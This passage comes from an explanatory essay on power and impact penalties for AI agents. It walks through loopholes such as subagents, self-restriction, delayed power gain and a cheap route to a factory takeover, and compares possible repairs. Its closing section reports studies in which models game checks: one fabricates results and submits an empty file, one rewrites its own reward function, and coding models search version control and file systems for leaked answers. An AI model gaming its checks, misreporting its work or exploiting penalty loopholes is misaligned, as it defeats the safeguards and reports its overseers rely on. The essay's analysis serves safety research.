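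A well-intended measure can still get in people's way. An irreversible decision removes the option to change one's mind, so Heitzig and Potham's system would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In their example, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, the system waits until it receives the same order twice. The system would also withhold a dangerous tool from someone it expected to misuse the tool.

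Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about what people care about. She said designers could supply it by giving more weight to the options that matter most to people. Heitzig and Potham avoid such judgements by treating all possible goals alike, but they still have to choose which goals to include and how finely to divide them. They warn that a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate picture of people and their goals. They also expect disputes over who counts as human in very large settings.

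## Which loopholes survive which repairs

Most of the repairs so far block only one exploit. A constant divisor, for example, stops an agent from enlarging the divisor but doesn't stop it from using subagents. Designers could instead change the penalty as a whole. They could penalize losses again, penalize the power an agent holds instead of changes in it, stop measuring what the agent could do at its best, or rely on a very high penalty weight. The worked figures for these repairs are derived from the definitions and are not published findings.

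### Charging for losses again

Suppose losses have a weight of their own, μ:

penalty = λ × gain in power + μ × loss of power

The penalty is one-sided when μ = 0 and two-sided when μ = λ, and it refunds losses when μ = −λ.

A positive μ closes the exploits in which an agent throws away most of its power. An agent checked only at the end can no longer finish its work and then destroy itself without penalty. Armstrong's robot no longer benefits from permanently blocking its southward moves, because the two-sided penalty for doing so is 0.93λ, about twelve times the penalty for walking past the red button unblocked. Short restrictions are penalized more than before, but still less than honest behaviour. With a five-turn block, the penalty for the whole trip is 0.048λ instead of 0.076λ.

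A two-sided penalty does almost nothing about power that returns by itself, because this exploit depends on delay and the loss of power is only a by-product. When the dormant agent ordered the upgrade that doubled its income after seven idle steps, its measured power fell from 10 to 9.57. The two-sided penalty for that drop is 0.43λ, compared with 10λ for doubling its power directly. If the upgrade brought 2.09 points per step instead of 2, measured power would stay at almost exactly 10, and the order would incur virtually no penalty, whether one-sided or two-sided.

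The repair also penalises mild behaviour. Suppose a robot has finished a job, and its designers ask it to return a forklift that accounts for 4 of its 10 units of measured power. If the robot would still have the forklift after doing nothing, returning it incurs a penalty of 4μ and keeping it incurs none. An agent under this penalty therefore has a reason to keep whatever it has been lent.

With the own-goal penalty, a small μ cannot separate good losses from bad ones. As noted earlier, Equation 5's divisor penalizes the one-time delivery and the use of the town's entire stock of steel equally. With a constant divisor of 1, the delivery earns 5 points and a penalty of 5μ, while using the steel earns 100 points and a penalty of 100μ, so any μ below 1 permits both and any μ above 1 forbids both. In each case the agent turns all its attainable utility into reward, and its own goal contains no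 other information about what it has used up. Auxiliary goals do contain such information, which is why the original penalty could treat one car and a hundred cars differently.

### Charging for the level of power

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested penalizing an agent for being in a position to do damage, whether or not it does any. For example, they would rather a cleaning robot left its water bucket outside when it enters a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it has no plan to do any wet cleaning inside. They considered empowerment as a way to measure this potential for damage. Empowerment was also used to measure a bystander's power in the gridworlds described earlier.

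A penalty on the level of power is simply

penalty = λ × P(current state)

at every step. It needs no baseline, so it makes no difference how the agent came by its power. The dormant agent pays for 20 units at every step once its upgrade is in place, even though it did nothing while its power rose. Falling to 7 and returning to 10 has no special cost or benefit beyond a saving of 3λ for each step spent at 7.

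The one-sided penalty did not penalize the agent for burning the bridge, but a level penalty rewards it for doing so, because lowering its power from 10 to 8 reduces the penalty by 2λ at every later step. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) notes this problem and gives the example of an agent that destroys a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

If the measure is attainable utility for the agent's own goal, there may be no useful weight at all. With γ = 0.9, an agent that earns r points per step for ever has a measured power of 10r, so it keeps

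r − 10λr = r(1 − 10λ)

per step after the penalty. When λ is below 0.1, two presses are still twice as good as one, and a thousand presses are a thousand times as good. When λ is above 0.1, every job loses points and the best plan is to self-destruct immediately. The penalty does discourage hoarding. At λ = 0.05, an agent whose only prospect is a reward 19 steps away pays for that prospect 20 times, which uses up its entire value.

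Empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's goal, but it has other faults. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that can cut the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent has maximal empowerment if someone writes down everything it does, even if the notes affect nothing else. Turner objects in his thesis that the measure can jump when designers change the number of steps it looks ahead. Suppose a robot on an open grid stands two moves from a control panel with 1,024 settings. Within two steps, it can reach any of 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. Within three steps, it can also choose any setting, so its empowerment is more than 10 bits. Under the two-step measure, the robot could wait near the panel indefinitely and receive only the lower penalty.

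Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing only a drop in empowerment compared with a baseline, and concluded that this would miss some side effects.

### Charging for what happens

Armstrong's diagnosis in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* suggests a different repair. An agent gains from restricting itself because the penalty depends on the best policy available to it, so designers could remove that policy from the formula and penalize what happens in the world instead, as the twenty billion questions proposal does. A robot that never presses the red button would then receive no penalty, whether or not it could go south, so it would gain nothing by blocking itself.

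A penalty that replaces the best policy with a fixed one still gives the agent a motive to restrict itself. Suppose the penalty measures the chance that a robot would press the red button on its next move if it picked at random among its five actions. When the robot is directly above the button, the chance is one in five. Blocking its own southward move cuts the chance to zero, which lowers the penalty. For a similar reason, Armstrong called penalties without the best policy only "kinda" time-consistent. To remove the motive entirely, the penalty has to ignore the agent's options and count only events.

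If the penalty covers only harmful acts, it no longer limits power. The cleaning robot may bring in the bucket as long as it spills nothing. In Armstrong's corridor with the glowing squares, a penalty for pressing the red button would let the robot learn to teleport as long as it didn't press the button. An agent could collect the access codes to every account in a company and incur no penalty until it moved some money, by which time people might be unable to stop it. Penalties on power are meant to apply earlier, while the agent is still gaining access.

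The repair also needs the right baseline. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that an agent that does nothing while its subagent acts escapes every penalty that uses a stepwise baseline, even one that counts only events. (If the world is partly random, the penalty may not be exactly zero, but it then reflects chance as well as the agent's impact.) If the baseline is inaction since the start, a subagent doesn't protect the agent from a penalty on events, because a broken window counts no matter who broke it.

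### Starting with a high λ

Turner's procedure starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent does something useful. It works only if reasonable plans become attractive well before catastrophic ones.

Suppose an agent has three plans, scored from 0 to 1 by its own goal. Doing nothing scores 0 with no penalty, a modest plan scores 0.5 with a penalty of λ, and taking over the factory scores 1 with a penalty of 10λ. The agent prefers the modest plan to doing nothing when λ is below 0.5. It prefers the takeover to the modest plan only when the extra 0.5 in score exceeds the extra 9λ in penalty, which happens when λ is below about 0.056. The agent is therefore useful and harmless when λ is between about 0.056 and 0.5, a ninefold range.

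Turner proved a general version of this, which is the source of the tenfold margin. If every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the penalty of any reasonable one, and the reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score, then no catastrophic plan can be best until λ has fallen to a third of the level at which a reasonable plan is best.

Lindner and colleagues warned that a designer might skip the useful range of λ, but this applies to lowering λ in equal steps. Turner increases 1/λ in equal steps, so λ runs through 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Because λ never falls by more than half in one step, it can't skip a ninefold range. The first value still has to be safe. Turner suggests using the impact of making a single paperclip to choose both that value and the step size.

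Now suppose the agent finds a cheaper route to the takeover.

| Penalty for the takeover | λ at which the modest plan is best | λ at which the takeover is best |
|---|---|---|
| 10λ | 0.056 to 0.5 | Below 0.056 |
| 3λ | 0.25 to 0.5 | Below 0.25 |
| 2λ | Never | Below 0.5 |
| 0.5λ | Never | Below 2 |
| 0 | Never | Any |

If an exploit incurs no penalty, the agent takes over the factory on the first run, at the setting that was supposed to make it inert. Raising λ only makes matters worse. At λ = 100, the modest plan is worth −99.5, doing nothing is worth 0 and the takeover is still worth 1. An exploit that incurs some penalty can be just as damaging. In this example, the takeover scores twice as much as the modest plan, so the designers will never see the modest plan unless the takeover's penalty is more than twice as large.

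Overman and Bayati adjust λ automatically for language-model agents, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. This removes much of the guesswork in choosing λ, but it works only if people notice the harm and can recover from it.

### The repairs compared

In the table, "closed" means a trick no longer gains the agent anything, "dearer" means it still works but gains the agent less, and "open" means it works about as well as before. Each column shows the effect of one change to a one-sided penalty with auxiliary goals and a stepwise inaction baseline. The row for resets assumes that the designers re-record the reference level after each task, and the row for the divisor assumes equation 5.

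| Exploit | Charge losses | Charge the level | Charge only events | High λ, then lower | Rollouts | Own goal as measure | Term for others' options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recovery | Open | Closed | Open | Open | Dearer | Open | Open |
| Gain before a reset | Open | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Self-restriction | Dearer | Open | Closed | Open | Open | Dearer | Open |
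| Enlarged divisor | Open | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Subagent | Dearer | Open | Open | Open | Dearer | Dearer | Dearer |
| Destroying others' options | Dearer | Open | Dearer | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

The automatic recovery loophole remains when power is measured using the agent's own goal, because the robot could order a second press from a supplier without changing its measured power. Rollouts increase the penalty for such delays, at least if designers apply the one-sided rule at each step of the forecast.

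Penalizing losses of power as well as gains doesn't help when the agent gains power just before a reset. The penalty for the gain is the same as before, and once the designers have recorded the new level, the agent is penalized for falling below it, which gives it a reason to keep the power. Rollouts stop only the variant in which the power arrives just after the reset.

A longer rollout forces an agent to restrict itself for longer, but a one-sided penalty does not punish the agent for restricting itself. If the penalty measures the agent's power to achieve its own goal, the restrictions do have a downside, because the agent gives up options that it might have used.

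A penalty on events removes the divisor exploit because it must also drop the divisor in equation 5, which depends on the best policy. A penalty on the level of power makes no comparison with inaction and does not require that divisor.

A critic in the discussion of Armstrong's post raised a complication that rollouts create for subagents. On a winding road, a car leaves the road at the next bend if the driver does nothing, so a stepwise penalty with rollouts can penalize the driver for every turn of the wheel. If staying on the road is worth 10 and crashing is worth 0, a one-sided penalty totals 200λ over twenty bends. An agent that builds a subagent to drive is penalized at most once, when it switches the subagent on, and then does nothing. Rollouts increase the penalty for building a subagent, but they also increase the benefit of having one.

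Adding a term for losses in other people's options raises the penalty on subagents, because the term counts those losses no matter which machine causes them. A subagent can still become powerful in ways that don't reduce people's options. The same term closes the loophole of destroying others' options only as far as designers can measure those options, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier. A penalty on events covers the bridge example if the designers' list of events includes it.

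As the λ column shows, increasing the penalty's weight closes none of these loopholes. Most of the exploits incur a penalty of zero, which stays zero at any weight. The other two incur a small penalty, but the enlarged divisor offset a tenfold margin in the galaxy example, and a gain in the last of 100 steps is penalized a hundredth as much as the same gain in the first.

A penalty on events that uses inaction since the start as its baseline, with no resets, closes every loophole except the one in the last row. An agent under this penalty has no use for the other tricks because it can gain power openly. To keep a penalty on power, designers could instead combine the own-goal measure, rollouts, a capped divisor and a term for other people, and never re-record the reference level. Automatic recovery, self-restriction and subagents would still work, but the agent would lose points by using them.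 It matters how large that loss is and whether it grows with λ. Under equation 5 without rollouts, building a subagent with the dated program lost the robot 14.6 of its 146 points at every λ.

### Whether patching converges

Turner and Armstrong both used Laplace's rule of succession but drew opposite lessons from the same history. Turner applied the rule to the flaws he had fixed, and Armstrong applied it to the measures he had broken. After n successes in n attempts, the rule estimates the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2).

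Turner and Armstrong can both be right, because Turner counted objections solved and Armstrong counted measures broken. If Turner had solved five objections out of five, the rule would give him a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of solving the next one, but only a 6/16 chance, or 38%, of solving the next ten in a row. If Armstrong had broken five measures out of five, his chance of breaking the next would also be 86%. A designer who can answer almost any single objection may still never reach a safe formula if there are enough flaws.

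The disagreement is therefore about how many flaws remain. One reader told Turner that his inductive argument gave as much reason to expect an endless series of problems and patches as to expect success. Turner answered that he expected the patches to run out because the idea behind them was simple. An agent should pursue its goal but be penalized for becoming more able to achieve it. He would find it quite surprising if there were no clean way to write that down, though he thought there was a significant chance that Armstrong was right. Armstrong's reason was harder to examine because he felt that all impact measures fail for the same underlying reason but could not put that reason into words. He said he had known subagents would be a problem long before he could show it formally. He expected the penalty to fail for superintelligent systems, though he hoped it would work.

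In 2020, Turner gave a 70% probability to the catastrophic convergence conjecture and an 85% probability that, if the conjecture is true, his penalty, understood as a concept, prevents catastrophe. Together, these imply about a 60% probability that both claims hold. He gave only a 25% probability to the existence of a simple formula that avoids catastrophe. He said the research was making progress but had not reached its goal.

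The four changes that led to equation 5 are a small test of the dispute, and on balance they favour Armstrong. Each fixed a real fault but opened or widened another gap. For example, the new divisor introduced the exploit with expiring offers. Turner could fairly reply that the final formula is easier to understand than the original and that people can test its incentives by experiment. The table also supports him in part, because an agent must give up more to exploit some flaws than others.

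*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka on a grant for Turner's research. Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and said several other researchers agreed. He still supported the grant because of how Turner worked, and some researchers whose judgment he trusted were excited about the measures themselves.

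*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for what people really want. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. A patch to a penalty adds very little information, so this result counts against trying to perfect a reward one correction at a time. However, the paper also shows that the proxy can be useful if designers limit the agent's capabilities enough. A power penalty is an attempt at such a limit, so the paper gives a reason to want a penalty but little evidence about whether this one can be made to work.

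### How far this applies to trained models

All of these exploits assume an agent that knows the penalty formula and finds the best plan under it. Turner later warned against thinking of trained systems this way, arguing in 2022 that reward is not generally what a system trained by reinforcement learning aims at. In the training methods he had in mind, reward adjusts a network so that the computations that led to it become more likely to recur. A robot trained to put away rubbish may end up caring about rubbish, or about nothing in particular, and have no interest in the button that delivers its reward. Turner has since added a note to his post on equation 5, saying that the post mistakenly treats reward functions as if they specified goals.

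On this view, a loophole in a penalty matters if the agent happens to use it during training, because nothing then discourages the behaviour. The loophole doesn't automatically make the agent look for it.

Some researchers reject the general claim. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another objection is that training could produce a network that plans towards reward, even if the training method does no planning. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before this kind of training begins. He still sees little evidence that models want reward for its own sake, though plenty that they find unintended ways to score well. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model rewrote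 its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave thirteen models from four companies multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by an unintended shortcut. Depending on the model, 0% to 13.9% of runs used shortcuts. In one run, a model noticed that the checker never opened the file the model was supposed to produce, so it invented plausible results and submitted an empty file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained mostly on examples, had a rate of 0.6%. All of their training after the base model differed, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Thaman also cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which a model that learned to exploit its training rewards went on to deceive and to attempt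 sabotage in some other tests.

The closest match to the exploits here is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which converted a set of classic gridworlds to text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in them. One world rewards a boat for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, to encourage it to complete laps. The models learned to keep stepping onto an arrow and back off again, much as the simulated cyclist rode in circles. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward reached about 22, while the hidden score for doing what the designers wanted ended near 0 out of about 50. The models had shown no such gap before training. GPT-5-mini did the same without any training in that world, and continued after noting that it had been going back and forth.

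These models found a nearby source of reward and stopped exploring other plans. The researchers could not get them to explore further with prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves or more detailed feedback. This suggests that an agent in training would find some of the loopholes in a one-sided penalty much sooner than others. Destroying an obstacle takes one step, so the agent would probably discover it early. The loophole that uses a subagent whose program depends on its completion date requires a long and exact sequence of actions, which trial and error is unlikely to produce. A model that could read or guess the penalty formula might still find this loophole by reasoning.

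Even if a penalty's formula had no loopholes, an agent could exploit errors in how the penalty is estimated. Nobody can calculate the attainable utility of a large trained model exactly, so designers would have to use a learned estimate. Turner and his co-authors did this with a two-sided penalty in SafeLife, a complex grid-based game, where a single auxiliary goal was enough to prevent side effects in at least some tasks.

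A model that has already learned to use one loophole may also keep looking for similar ones after they are closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, first in the project's history, then in its version-control files, then across the whole file system. Gui attributes this to earlier training environments in which such searches had worked.
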